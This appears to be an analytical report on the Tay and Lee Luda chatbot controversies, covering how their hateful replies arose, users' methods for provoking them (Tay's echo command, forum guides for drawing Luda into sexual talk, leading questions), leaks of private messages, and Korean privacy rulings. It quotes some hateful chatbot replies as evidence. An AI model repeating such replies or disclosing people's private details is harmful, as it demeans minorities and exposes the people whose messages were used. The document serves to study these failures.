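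A reply that matches a month-old tweet can't have come from what users taught Tay on launch day, unless one of them happened to retype the tweet. But one pair of tweets isn't enough to support a claim about most of Tay's notable replies, and people on Twitter often make the same short joke independently. Merity's account is still the simplest of the three for the abuse that users didn't dictate, because it relies only on Microsoft's earlier statement that Tay's main source was public data.

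The best-known tweet that no user dictated to Tay was its answer when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The Guardian found the conversation, which had been unremarkable until that question, and The Verge reported it. Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that nobody had used the echo command.

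The reply takes Gervais's name and the subject of atheism from the question, which suggests that Tay assembled it instead of copying a whole tweet. Thomas thought the program had drawn on a large body of text that linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and had fitted them into a sentence where they didn't belong. He pointed out that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, the same sentence pattern could have produced the harmless answer that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. A joke template written by Microsoft's comedians, with gaps for names and topics, could have produced a similar reply.

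Tay could easily have picked up the association between Hitler and atheism from text written before its launch, since people had argued about the two online for years. It could also have learned it live from users, who were sending it messages about Hitler that day. The Verge favored the second explanation and took the tweet as a sign that some of what people told Tay was "sinking in," but the tweet alone can't show which explanation is right.

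The Holocaust reply is even harder to trace. According to The Washington Post, a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay answered that it was made up. Those words are offensive only because of the question. People often use them about rumors, excuses and films, so a program generating a plausible reply to "did this happen?" could produce them without having any text about the Holocaust. The answer could equally well have come from a Holocaust denier's old tweet or a message that someone sent Tay that afternoon.

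The photo captions could offend in the same way. Merity noted that Tay had only a small number of phrases for pictures of faces, so a user could make it post something vile just by choosing the picture. Zhou and colleagues, writing about XiaoIce, warn that even a plain "Yes" can offend in some contexts. Removing every offensive sentence from a chatbot's data would not prevent such replies.

Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found that over about fifteen hours, it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now." Some people who tweeted "Bruce Jenner", the former name of the transgender athlete and television personality Caitlyn Jenner, got a reply praising her as a hero and a beautiful woman. Another reply was "caitlyn jenner isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" The Verge reports that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either reply, but it doesn't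 say the same of the tweets about feminism, so users may have dictated some of those.

These contradictions fit Merity's account. A program that draws on old tweets by many people will produce conflicting opinions, because those people disagreed with one another. The hostile line about Jenner also refers to an award that Glamour magazine gave her in late 2015, so people had months to write such remarks before Tay's launch.

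If a hostile crowd had been teaching Tay, its replies should have become more hostile as the day went on. The Verge gives no times for the tweets, so its examples can't show whether they did. If all the friendly replies came in the morning and all the hostile ones at night, that would be some evidence of live learning. Even a mixture wouldn't rule it out, because many of Tay's users were friendly and Tay could have learned from them too.

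### What XiaoIce's design suggests about Tay

Neff and Nagy report that Microsoft built Tay on XiaoIce's technology. Zhou and colleagues describe in detail how XiaoIce chooses what to say, but their paper doesn't mention Tay.

XiaoIce first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then labels the message's topic, purpose and mood, and collects possible replies from up to three sources:

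- **Message-and-reply pairs.** The program searches a database of pairs for messages like the user's and retrieves up to 400 replies. Microsoft took the pairs from social networks, forums and news comments, and later also from XiaoIce's own chats.
- **Single sentences.** It can retrieve up to 400 more candidates from a store of sentences from public lectures and news articles.
- **A neural network.** This is a model that has learned from the stored pairs to compose replies of its own, and it supplies up to 20.

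A second program scores every candidate. The score depends on how well the reply fits the message and the earlier conversation, and whether it suits XiaoIce's persona. For replies from the database of pairs, it also depends on how closely the user's message matches the one that originally drew the reply. Microsoft trained this program on examples rated from 0 to 2, where 0 meant that the reply would probably end the conversation and 2 that it would probably keep it going. XiaoIce then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. If there are none, or if the user's message contains something improper, it uses a line an editor wrote.

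A chatbot with this design could easily have behaved like Tay. The random choice would let it give opposite answers to people who sent the same two words about Jenner. Lines written by editors would explain the canned answers that Ars Technica noticed on subjects such as Eric Garner's death. Retrieval would also explain Merity's duplicated tweet more simply than his own suggestion that Tay ran on a neural network that had overfitted its training data.

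The dates are also evidence against Tay having run on a neural network. Zhou and colleagues list neural generation as a new feature of the version of XiaoIce that Microsoft released in August 2017, seventeen months after Tay. The first version of XiaoIce relied on retrieval. In one of their tests, human judges rated the retrieval system's replies 0.87 out of 2 on average, the neural network's 0.40, and those of a combination of the two 1.09. Microsoft would have had little reason to let such a network run Tay by itself in early 2016. But its researchers were already experimenting with such networks that year, and the Gervais reply suggests that some part of Tay could put sentences together.

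A chatbot that retrieves its replies can still learn from users. XiaoIce now takes most of its replies from its own past chats, so what users type can affect what other users later read. Zhou and colleagues don't say how often Microsoft adds new chats to the database. If Tay's engineers had added new chats continuously, a line typed at noon could have reached a stranger by evening, but if they had planned to add them once a week, no line from March 23 could have reached another user through the database before Tay went offline.

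Microsoft's filter for the pairs also keeps only replies that suit the persona, and XiaoIce's persona is a sympathetic and affectionate 18-year-old. A similar filter for a persona with "zero chill" might have let much more through.

All this evidence is indirect, because the paper describes a product that Microsoft had been improving for more than four years, and Tay may have differed from it in any of these respects.

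An anonymous comment under Thomas's first post seems to support the comparison, but nobody has confirmed who wrote it, and it shouldn't count as evidence. The commenter claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research and to have left because of the direction the project took. "Tay is a search engine", the commenter wrote, and had nothing to do with AI. XiaoIce does use search software to find its replies, so the description would fit a chatbot built the same way, but anyone who knew a little about XiaoIce could have made the same guess. Thomas asked whether Tay had used ALICE, and no answer appears on the page.

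Microsoft's staff do not appear to have published a technical account of Tay since. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, has said that Tay greatly influenced the company's approach to AI. Diana Kelley, a Microsoft cybersecurity executive, spoke in 2019 about what staff had learned from the episode, but neither she nor Nadella explained how Tay generated its text.

### What would settle the question

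The threads show that users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets and that Tay also produced offensive replies nobody had dictated. It is plausible, but unproven, that Tay retrieved most of its replies from a database and that most of the undictated abuse came from text collected before the launch. Tay may also have learned from users while it was live, but there is no documented case of this, and MITRE should mark the last step of its account as unconfirmed.

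A complete archive of Tay's tweets would help, especially if it included timestamps and the messages Tay was answering. Researchers could then count how many offensive tweets users dictated. They could also look for phrases that one user introduced and Tay later sent to someone else.

No such archive seems to be public. In *TayTweets Dataset*, on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, a researcher looking for one could point only to a partial capture without the full metadata, and assumed that Twitter still had the tweets in its databases. Honkware has posted a file of Tay's tweets, *TayAITweets*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. It has between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, so it covers at most about a tenth of Tay's output.

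Even a full archive might not show where the Gervais and Holocaust replies came from. To find out, an engineer would need a copy of Tay from the morning of March 23, before the public had talked to it. They could then ask it the same questions many times, in case its replies were partly random. If it sometimes gave the same answers, Tay could have produced them without learning from its users. If it never did, the engineer could compare the copy's database and model with Tay's from midnight to see what had changed during the day.

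Only Microsoft could run this test, and it may no longer have the material. Its policy allowed it to keep anonymized conversations with Tay for up to a year. A week after the launch, Hammond still hoped that Tay would come back and explain "the source of each and every one of its tweets" in a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

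## What did Lee Luda say, and where did its words come from?

Outsiders have had to guess how Tay chose its words, but South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated the company behind Luda and published its findings. They are evidence against the popular story that users taught Luda to be hateful.

### Twenty days on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab began testing Luda with volunteers on June 15, 2020, six months before the public launch. *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot “Iruda” Case and Its Implications* (Choi and Hong, 2021) puts the number of testers at 1,500, while Kim Jong-yoon, the company's chief executive, later said there were about 2,000. Luda's persona was a student who liked fried chicken and the pop group Blackpink.

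Luda quickly became popular with young people. By early January it had 320,000 users, 85% of them teenagers, and about 210,000 users chatted with it each day, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*. Users liked that it kept conversations going naturally and imitated their way of writing.

The press wrote little about Luda until the controversy began. Choi and Hong searched the news pages of Naver, a large South Korean web portal, and found six usable articles about Luda from the nearly seven months before January 8, 2021, and 340 from the next five days. A program that groups articles by the words they share sorted those 340 into five topics: users' sexual harassment of Luda (61 articles), Luda's discriminatory remarks (81), the collection of private messages without consent (72), leaked personal details (40) and the suspension of the service (86).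 Reporters wrote about these complaints separately at the time, though people now often treat them as one.

The sexual harassment came to light first, after someone posted about Luda on the forum Arca Live on December 30. Kim responded to critics on the company's blog on Friday, January 8. By the end of that weekend, screenshots of hostile replies were circulating widely, and users of Science of Love, the dating app that had supplied many of the messages used to build Luda, were protesting that their private chats had leaked. Scatter Lab announced the suspension on Monday, January 11, and carried it out the next day, so news reports give both dates.

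### What users did to Luda

Several guides on forums used mostly by men explained how to draw Luda into sexual conversations, according to *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025). One post, titled "How to make Luda a sex slave", included screenshots as proof. Some users described this as training the chatbot, *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reports.

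"Training" is probably the wrong word for what these users did. Luda's stored sentences came from people's private chats, many of them between couples, so users didn't have to teach it any sexual language. If a user kept steering toward sex, the best-fitting replies would be ones that women had sent in similar conversations. The guides are also weak evidence that Luda wasn't changing for everyone. If one user's efforts had carried over to other people's chats, readers would have had less need to follow the steps themselves. People were sharing a method, as 4chan users had done with the instructions for Tay's echo command.

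Kim wrote on the blog that Scatter Lab's earlier services had made it obvious that people would abuse the chatbot this way, The Korea Herald reported. The company had therefore blocked certain keywords, but Kim conceded that a keyword filter couldn't prevent every inappropriate conversation. Users can get around a blocked word with a euphemism.

Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, objected to the persona. He wrote on Facebook that young women are easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen a different age and gender. Kim answered that people abuse chatbots of either sex, and that Scatter Lab was also considering a male chatbot but had finished the female one first. Months later, in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Kim added that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda. These answers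 don't really address the objection that a young female persona would attract more abuse than another one. Scatter Lab could have tested that by giving some of its volunteers a different persona, but it doesn't seem to have published any such comparison.

Not everyone who posted about Luda abused it. For *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 639 screenshots of chats that users posted between January 1 and 8 on a Luda fan board at DC Inside, a South Korean site similar to Reddit. Three researchers compared what each user wrote to Luda with the title the user gave the post. They labeled 49 posts as sincerely friendly and 82 as sincerely negative, for instance because the user was annoyed by a malfunction. In 104 posts, which they called "double-faced", the user was pleasant to Luda in the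 chat but mocked it in the title. Another 62 expressed surprise at how human Luda seemed. The researchers couldn't judge the user's attitude in the remaining 342.

These numbers don't show how common abuse was among Luda's users, because people chose which chats to post, and the posts came from a single forum. The researchers also agreed less often about the double-faced posts than about any other group. But they noticed that when double-faced users disclosed nothing about themselves, those users were usually asking malicious questions about sexism and other social issues. So at least some people were trying to get Luda to make offensive remarks about these subjects before most of the public had heard of the chatbot.

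### What Luda replied

A question alone was often enough to get a hostile reply from Luda. *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* (Moon, 2021) reports that when asked about lesbianism, Luda answered "I really hate it" and "It's disgusting." Bu reports in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that it called Black people creepy and the subway seats reserved for pregnant women disgusting.

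Some users asked leading questions. One asked, "Do you mean women's rights are not important?" and Luda replied, "I personally think so." In a screenshot that Lee Jae-woong shared, a user asked Luda why it disliked lesbians. Luda answered that it really hated "that", which it said seemed low-class. Asia Economy's translation has the word "homosexuality" in brackets after "that", so the reporter or translator probably added it. If so, Luda didn't name what it hated, and only the user's question made the reply a remark about lesbians.

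Translation can make a reply look better or worse than it was. When someone asked Luda about being disabled, Moon gives its answer as "I'd rather die," but Bu gives it as "They have no choice but to die." Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so an English translator has to supply one. The first version is a thoughtless remark about how the speaker would feel, while the second comes close to saying that disabled people should die. Either could hurt a disabled reader, but the second is more hateful.

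On the day it announced the suspension, Scatter Lab said it sincerely apologized for discriminatory remarks against "certain minority groups", according to Bu, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Later that week it wrote in an email that the comments "do not reflect the company's stance", as Chae (2021) reported in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*. It had also told Moon that when users raised subjects connected with prejudice, Luda only passed on what it had heard. Moon took this as an attempt to blame everyone else. The explanation was a fairly accurate account of how the program worked, but a poor excuse, since Scatter Lab had chosen what Luda was given.

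Nobody has published a count of the hostile replies. The press kept quoting the same few screenshots, but Luda had had 70 million "conversations" by early January. If each of those contained one reply, and one reply in 100,000 was hateful, Luda would have sent about 700 hateful replies. The screenshots are therefore compatible with a chatbot that was nearly always harmless, though users who asked about lesbians may have been much more likely to get a hateful reply.

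### From a couple's chat to Luda's answer

Imagine that Sora, who is 24, wants to know whether her boyfriend Jiho is losing interest. She exports their chat history from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, uploads it to an app called Science of Love, and pays a fee for a report on how much affection the messages show. The history includes a conversation from an evening when moths got into her bathroom. Jiho asked, "Why do you hate them so much?" and Sora replied, "They're disgusting. They give me goosebumps."

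Scatter Lab kept histories like this one. Users of Science of Love and an earlier app, Text At, had supplied the 9.4 billion messages behind Luda's model. Many news reports, following Scatter Lab's publicity, give the figure as 10 billion "conversations", but those must be single messages. Even 9.4 billion is about 15,700 for each of the 600,000 users, which is plausible for messages in a couple's chat history but not for separate conversations.

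Sora's answer about the moths would have been one of billions of training examples, and it would have made the model very slightly more likely to answer a question beginning "why do you hate" with a reason.

Scatter Lab then built the response database. It held about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, according to every published account of the regulator's decision, including Park's and Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). These accounts all rely on the regulator's announcement, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the number. But the regulator had visited Scatter Lab's office to investigate, and the company accepted its decision. A database of that size would contain about one in 94 sentences from the training data. Sora's sentence, but not Jiho's, could be among them because of her age and sex.

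A stranger now asks Luda, "Why do you dislike lesbians?" The program fetches and ranks stored sentences, and Sora's fits very well because it gives a reason for disliking something and "they" can refer to anyone. Luda sends Sora's complaint about moths, which is a homophobic remark when it answers this question.

Scatter Lab's filters wouldn't have stopped Sora's sentence. The company had picked out biased and violent words from its testers' conversations and banned Luda from using them, but the sentence contains no such words, and neither do most of the replies that caused the outcry, at least in translation. Like Tay's answer about the Holocaust, "I really hate it" and "I'd rather die" are offensive only because of the question. Kim later made the same point about the sentence "I don't like that person." To catch such replies, a filter has to check the user's message and the answer together.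 Scatter Lab could have blocked every message that mentioned lesbians, but then a lesbian user couldn't have told Luda about her girlfriend.

Kim blamed the small number of testers, since Scatter Lab had collected its banned words from about 2,000 people, while 820,000 eventually talked to Luda. More testers would have found more bad words, and probably some of the questions that drew bad answers. Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, also thought the company should have run more simulations and tests before launch. But volunteers chatting about their day may never ask a chatbot about disabled people. A few testers with a list of such questions would probably have found the problem within an afternoon.

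The size of the database made it hard to check by hand. At five seconds a sentence, reading 100 million sentences once would take about 139,000 hours, or nearly 70 years of full-time work. At that speed, one person could read the 127,712 sentences in Hancock and colleagues' chatbot in about a month. A smaller database would have made Luda more repetitive and probably less popular, but Scatter Lab could have paid people to read it.

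The moths are invented, and the real sentences may have been prejudiced from the start, since "low-class" is an odd thing to say about an insect. Suppose Sora really had been writing about lesbians. Only Jiho would have read her message, and because he knew her, he could have argued with her or noticed later that she had changed her mind. Luda might send the same sentence, without Sora's knowledge, to a 15-year-old girl who is asking because she thinks she may be a lesbian, and then to anyone else who asks a similar question. The girl would see it as the opinion of a popular character that a company had introduced to the public as a friend.

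### Names, addresses and account numbers

The same design made Luda likely to reveal facts about real people. When a user asks a chatbot of this kind where it lives, it looks for a sentence that somebody once wrote in answer to that question. Moon reports that when a user asked Luda for its home address, it sent someone else's address.

Users also reported seeing real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders. Some said that when they told Luda an ex-lover's pet name for them, it began to write as the ex had. This could have happened, because an unusual pet name may appear in only one couple's stored messages, and a program that looks for similar messages could then pick replies from that couple's chats. But Luda wrote like a young woman talking to her boyfriend whatever anyone typed, so a user who was thinking about an ex could easily have imagined the resemblance.

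Reports that Luda leaked personal information became more definite as people repeated them. In January 2021, Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) described the leaks as something "some claimed". A month later, *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) stated as fact that Luda had given out app users' names, addresses and account numbers. Oh adds apartment and building numbers. None of the three reproduces an exchange traced to a real person's chat history.

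On January 11 Scatter Lab said that it had de-identified all the training data, including by deleting names, phone numbers, addresses, digits and English text. Within two days it admitted that its automatic filter had missed some names, depending on the context. In August Kim said that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics". By "mosaics" Kim probably meant screenshots that somebody had partly blurred. But a considerate user who had received a stranger's address would blur it before posting, so blurring isn't evidence of a fake. Kim didn't say how many of the 19 were blurred and how many were doctored.

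The regulator's findings contradict the company's first claim. The regulator concluded that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages. According to Park, it also objected that the company had not pseudonymized the messages in the response database. Kim could still be right that Scatter Lab had stripped the digits from that database, because pseudonymization requires more than removing digits. If so, Luda couldn't have sent an account number unless someone had spelled it out in Korean words, but it could still have sent a first name or the name of a neighborhood or apartment complex.

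A sample of Scatter Lab's data gives some idea of how often the name filter failed. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company had a set of KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. Scatter Lab said that it had removed real names from these messages automatically but had missed some, as Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. The regulator counted 22 first names and 34 names of districts or neighborhoods in 1,431 sentences, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. This is about one first name in every 65 sentences. At the same rate, a database of 100 million sentences would contain about 1.5 million first names. Scatter Lab may have filtered the response database better than this sample, so the real number could be much lower. But even if the filter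 had missed only a hundredth as many, about 15,000 would have remained.

Names are hard to remove from Korean text partly because many are also ordinary words. Haneul, for example, is a first name that also means "sky". A program that deletes it everywhere will also remove it from sentences about the weather, and one that uses context to pick out names will sometimes miss one. Lee Luda's name has the same problem, since *iruda* is a Korean verb meaning "to achieve".

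A perfect name filter wouldn't have been enough either. Suppose a woman writes to her boyfriend, "Minjun, nobody at the kindergarten in Okcheon knows you take pills for panic attacks. You're the only man there, so they'd talk." The filter deletes "Minjun". The rest of the message contains no digits, English or offensive words, so it goes into the database. Most people who received it from Luda wouldn't know whom it was about, but a parent with a child at that kindergarten would, and would also learn that he takes pills for panic attacks, which he had told only his girlfriend.

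Scatter Lab could also delete "Okcheon". The sentence would then identify Minjun to far fewer people, though a colleague who already wondered about him might still recognize him. To be safe, the company would have to remove the kindergarten, the pills and the fact that he is the only man, which would leave almost nothing to send. Whether a sentence identifies someone depends on what its reader already knows, and Scatter Lab couldn't know that about 750,000 strangers. Partly for this reason, Kim promised that the next version of Luda would say only sentences that weren't in its database.

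### Did Luda learn from its users?

Many writers have assumed that Luda learned from its users. During the controversy, Asia Economy's *'Iruda' and Artificial Intelligence Ethics* described Luda as a chatbot that learned from conversations with users, who had exploited this by training it as a sexual object. Jul Parke, a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto, went further in an article republished by Asia Times. Parke wrote that media investigations had found that Luda began expressing hateful views after some users deliberately "trained" it with toxic language. But Parke gives no example of Luda repeating to one user a phrase it had learned from another.

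Luda's hostile replies don't seem to have come from a command like Tay's "repeat after me". In the published exchanges, the user asks a question and Luda answers with words that weren't in it. Someone could have cropped out an earlier instruction, but none of the reports mentions such a command.

Live learning is unlikely because Scatter Lab would have had to add one user's insult to the response database before Luda could repeat it to another user, and the regulator described that database as sentences from KakaoTalk. Live learning could still have changed which of those sentences Luda chose, but on January 8, while the service was still running, Kim denied that Luda learned immediately from its chats. Kim had a reason to distinguish Luda from Tay, but it would also have been convenient for Scatter Lab to blame the trolls for Luda's opinions, and the denial left the company's own data as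 the obvious source.

No one has shown that batch retraining had happened either. Kim expected the first results of the planned retraining by the end of March, but Scatter Lab suspended the service in January. The company's one documented use of earlier conversations with Luda was to ban words taken from its testers' chats, which would have made Luda slightly less offensive.

Users influenced Luda within a conversation because it chose replies that fitted what they had written. They could lead it into sexual talk or get it to agree that women's rights don't matter. But its replies were sentences already in the database, and there is no sign that one user's messages affected what Luda sent to anyone else.

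Luda therefore retrieved its hostile replies from the response database, and its training before the launch helped determine which sentences it retrieved. This is a firmer conclusion than anyone can reach about Tay, but we still don't know how many of the sentences were hateful when people first wrote them and how many became hateful only when Luda used them to answer a different question. To find out, someone would have had to look up each notorious reply in the database and read the chat it came from. The regulator was investigating privacy, and Chae noted in mid-January that nobody had reported an investigation into the remarks themselves. Scatter Lab had erased the database by August 2021.

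Luda did learn from users in another sense, since its words came from people who had used Science of Love and Text At. They were writing to their boyfriends and friends, not trying to corrupt a chatbot, and most had no idea that a chatbot would ever repeat their messages.

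## Was it lawful to build Luda from private messages?

Users gave Science of Love their chats to get reports on their relationships, but Scatter Lab used such chats to build Luda, a different product. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act generally forbids a company to collect personal information for one purpose and use it for another, unless the person consents or an exception applies. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe Luda as the first South Korean case to raise the question of whether training an AI on personal information falls outside the purpose for which a company collected it.

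### Did users agree by logging in?

Scatter Lab's main defense was that users had consented. The privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At listed "new service development" as a use of people's information, and the company treated anyone who logged in as having agreed. When users protested in January 2021, it apologized for not telling them specifically about the new use, as Choi Eun-young reported in Asia Economy. But Cho reports that even when the company issued a formal apology on January 13, it maintained that there was "no legal issue" with the consent.

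Four civic groups disputed this the same day. They objected to the app's statement "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy," because the law requires a company to obtain consent for each item separately, as Choi Seok-jin reported in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. Even a user who read the whole policy could not have told whether "new service development" meant a better dating report or a chatbot that sends her messages to strangers, and she might well have agreed only to the first.

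Park, a partner at the law firm Shin & Kim, says companies write such vague terms because they often collect data before they know what they will build with it, and later have trouble going back to everyone for new consent. So they ask for broad permission at the start, which may be too vague to count as consent.

Many companies face this difficulty, but it is a weak excuse for Scatter Lab. People were still using Science of Love, so the company could have asked each of them for consent the next time they opened the app. After the controversy started, it promised to add such a notice. A notice in the app wouldn't have reached people who had closed their accounts, but the company should have destroyed their data anyway.

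Consent was a harder problem for the people on the other side of the chats. Sora's boyfriend, Jiho, had never logged in, and Sora couldn't consent for him. If the two wrote about equally often, about half the messages she uploaded were his. Cho listed the lack of consent from users' partners among the main issues in the case.

### The exception for scientific research

Another defense would have covered Jiho's messages as well as Sora's. South Korean law allows companies to use pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research and record-keeping in the public interest, as Min explains in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*. "Scientific research" can include developing a new service, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a note on the Luda case for the firm's clients.

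To use this exception, Scatter Lab had to show that it had pseudonymized the messages and that building Luda was research. On the first point, the company said in January 2021 that it had de-identified the messages and that Luda's database consisted of separate, unconnected sentences. According to The Asia Business Daily, it also said there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak because the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored data as vectors (lists of numbers).

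The claim about the model is plausible because the model didn't write any sentences. But it doesn't justify the response database, which supplied Luda's sentences. Separating the sentences wouldn't have protected the man at the kindergarten in Okcheon either.

Park points out that companies have trouble judging how thoroughly they must remove personal details, and suggests not punishing a company that misses some unless it did so deliberately or through gross negligence. That seems fair when a filter overlooks a few names. It would have done little to help Scatter Lab, because the Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company hadn't removed any such details before training the model.

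### The Commission's decision

The Commission announced its decision on April 28, 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating. It ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices and to pay a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won, about $92,900 in total. This was the first time the South Korean government had penalized an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

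The Commission found eight violations, and the failings that Jo lists add up to that number:

- using KakaoTalk messages to train and run Luda, beyond the purpose for which the company had collected them
- failing to inform people clearly and obtain their consent
- processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent
- collecting the data of children under 14 through Text At and Science of Love without a guardian's consent
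- doing the same through Luda
- keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts
- failing to destroy, or store separately, the data of people who had been inactive for over a year
- publishing messages on GitHub with details that could identify someone

Scatter Lab set no age limit for its apps. Yonhap reports that the company collected data on 48,000 children through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda. The total is about 207,000, though a child who used two of the services may be counted twice.

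The Commission reasoned that users who accepted "new service development" had not consented to a service that could reveal their conversations to other people. They couldn't have expected Luda from those words, and Luda might harm them in ways they couldn't foresee, including by limiting their control over their own information.

Posting the data on GitHub violated a limit on the research exception. A company that shares pseudonymized data may not include information that someone could use to identify a particular person. The data included names and neighborhoods that the filter had missed, as well as people's gender and whether they were writing to a friend or a partner. The same rule seems to be a problem for Luda itself, which gave strangers one stored message at a time.

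Jo reports that the Commission considered both training the model and running the service to be beyond the original purpose. Shin & Kim's note describes a second violation that applies only to running the service, because Scatter Lab shared messages from the response database without pseudonymizing them. The concern about revealing conversations also applies mainly to the database. If Scatter Lab had trained its model on the chats but paid writers to produce the replies, it would have avoided the second violation, but it would still have needed valid consent or properly pseudonymized data for the training.

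According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that "even the experts did not agree" on these questions and that the debate had been more intense than ever before.

None of the violations Jo lists is specifically about the other person in each chat. The decision therefore seems to leave open whether a company may train on a couple's messages if only one of them has clearly consented.

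The Commission was enforcing a privacy law, so it ruled on how Scatter Lab handled personal data, not on Luda's hateful remarks. Nothing in the decision would have stopped the company from releasing a chatbot that called lesbians disgusting if it had obtained clear consent from everyone, removed the identifying details and kept children out.

The penalty was small for a case of this size. It came to about 172 won (15 cents) for each of the 600,000 users, or about $10 per million messages, far less than a company would have to pay people to write them. Discarding Luda's database and model probably cost Scatter Lab more than the penalty did.

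### The users' lawsuit

About 300 people joined a lawsuit against Scatter Lab in January 2021 through a website that organizes joint suits, as Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. Before suing for damages, they asked a court to preserve the full collection of KakaoTalk messages and Luda's response database. They feared they would have trouble proving harm if Scatter Lab destroyed the database.

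Other users were demanding that the company destroy everything. Both demands were reasonable, but nobody could fully satisfy both. Deleting the messages would prevent another leak, but a woman who thought Luda had repeated her words could then no longer check whether they were in the database.

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on June 12, 2025. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court found no clear and meaningful consent. The court also rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymized the data and that the training was scientific research.

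The ruling on research could affect other companies more than the ruling on pseudonymization. A company that loses only because it left names in the data can build a better filter, but no filter will bring it under the exception if training a commercial chatbot isn't scientific research. The lawyers at Shin & Kim had interpreted the law more permissively in 2021.

The court awarded between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won per person, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). The findings that Hogan Lovells summarizes concern what Scatter Lab itself did with the messages, although "data breach" may suggest that hackers stole them.

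If all of the roughly 300 people who joined the lawsuit at the start had won, the company would owe them between 30 million and 120 million won, at most about as much as the Commission's penalty. If all 600,000 users had sued and received the minimum, it would owe 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the penalty. The financial risk to such a company therefore depends mostly on how many people sue.

Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025. No Korean news outlet seems to have reported a ruling on the appeal since.

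### Training on conversations under current Korean rules

South Korean companies don't always need separate consent to train on what users type. Hwang Hye-jin, a lawyer at the firm DLG, describes the alternatives in the column *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* (방, 2026) and encourages companies not to give up on using data just because consent is hard to get.

A company may use personal information for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. It has to consider whether people could have expected the new use, whether it would unfairly harm their interests, and whether safeguards such as pseudonymization or encryption are in place. If it regularly uses data this way, it must publish its criteria for deciding. The Commission's 2026 guide to writing privacy policies cites the example of a company that uses conversations with its AI service to improve the service's answers. Hwang suggests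 that such a company tell users clearly about the training, let them opt out, and automatically remove details such as phone and account numbers.

This rule might have allowed Scatter Lab to improve Science of Love's dating reports. Luda would have been much harder to justify, because a chatbot that makes small talk with strangers has little to do with advice about a user's own relationship, and the Commission had already found that users couldn't have expected it.

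An opt-out also doesn't protect the people a user writes about. If a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend Minjun takes pills for panic attacks, only she sees the notice about training. Hwang acknowledges that conversations may contain other people's information, but the suggested notice and opt-out go only to the user.

The research exception still exists, and Hwang thinks it can cover AI development, including new services. A company that relies on it must store information that could re-identify people separately from the pseudonymized data, control access to each, and keep records of how it uses the data. Companies also have more guidance than Scatter Lab had. Hwawoo (2024), another law firm, reports that the Commission's 2022 guidelines covered only structured data, and that a revision in February 2024 extended them to data such as images and voice recordings. The Commission revised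 them again on March 31, 2026. Min contrasts South Korea's approach with the European Union's. In the EU, a company that wants to train an AI on personal data must first establish a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and pseudonymization only helps to justify that basis. In South Korea, pseudonymization is itself one of the conditions that make it lawful to use the data without consent.

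People have little power to stop companies from pseudonymizing their data. Five customers of SK Telecom, a mobile phone company, asked it to stop pseudonymizing their information, and the Seoul High Court sided with them. On July 18, 2025, the Supreme Court overturned that decision and sent the case back in *2024다210554 처리정지* (대법원, 2025). Lee (2025) reports in *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* that the judges considered pseudonymization a legitimate way to protect data because it reduces the risk that people will be identified.

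The law lets people demand that a company stop "processing" their data, but the court held that pseudonymization isn't processing. Open Net (2025), a South Korean civic group, disagrees, pointing out that the law's definition of processing includes destroying information and that pseudonymization destroys part of it. This is a strong objection to the court's reading of the word, regardless of how well pseudonymization protects people.

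The ruling also makes the question about scientific research in the Luda appeal more important. If training a commercial chatbot counts as scientific research, Scatter Lab could pseudonymize Sora's messages and train on them even if she refused consent.

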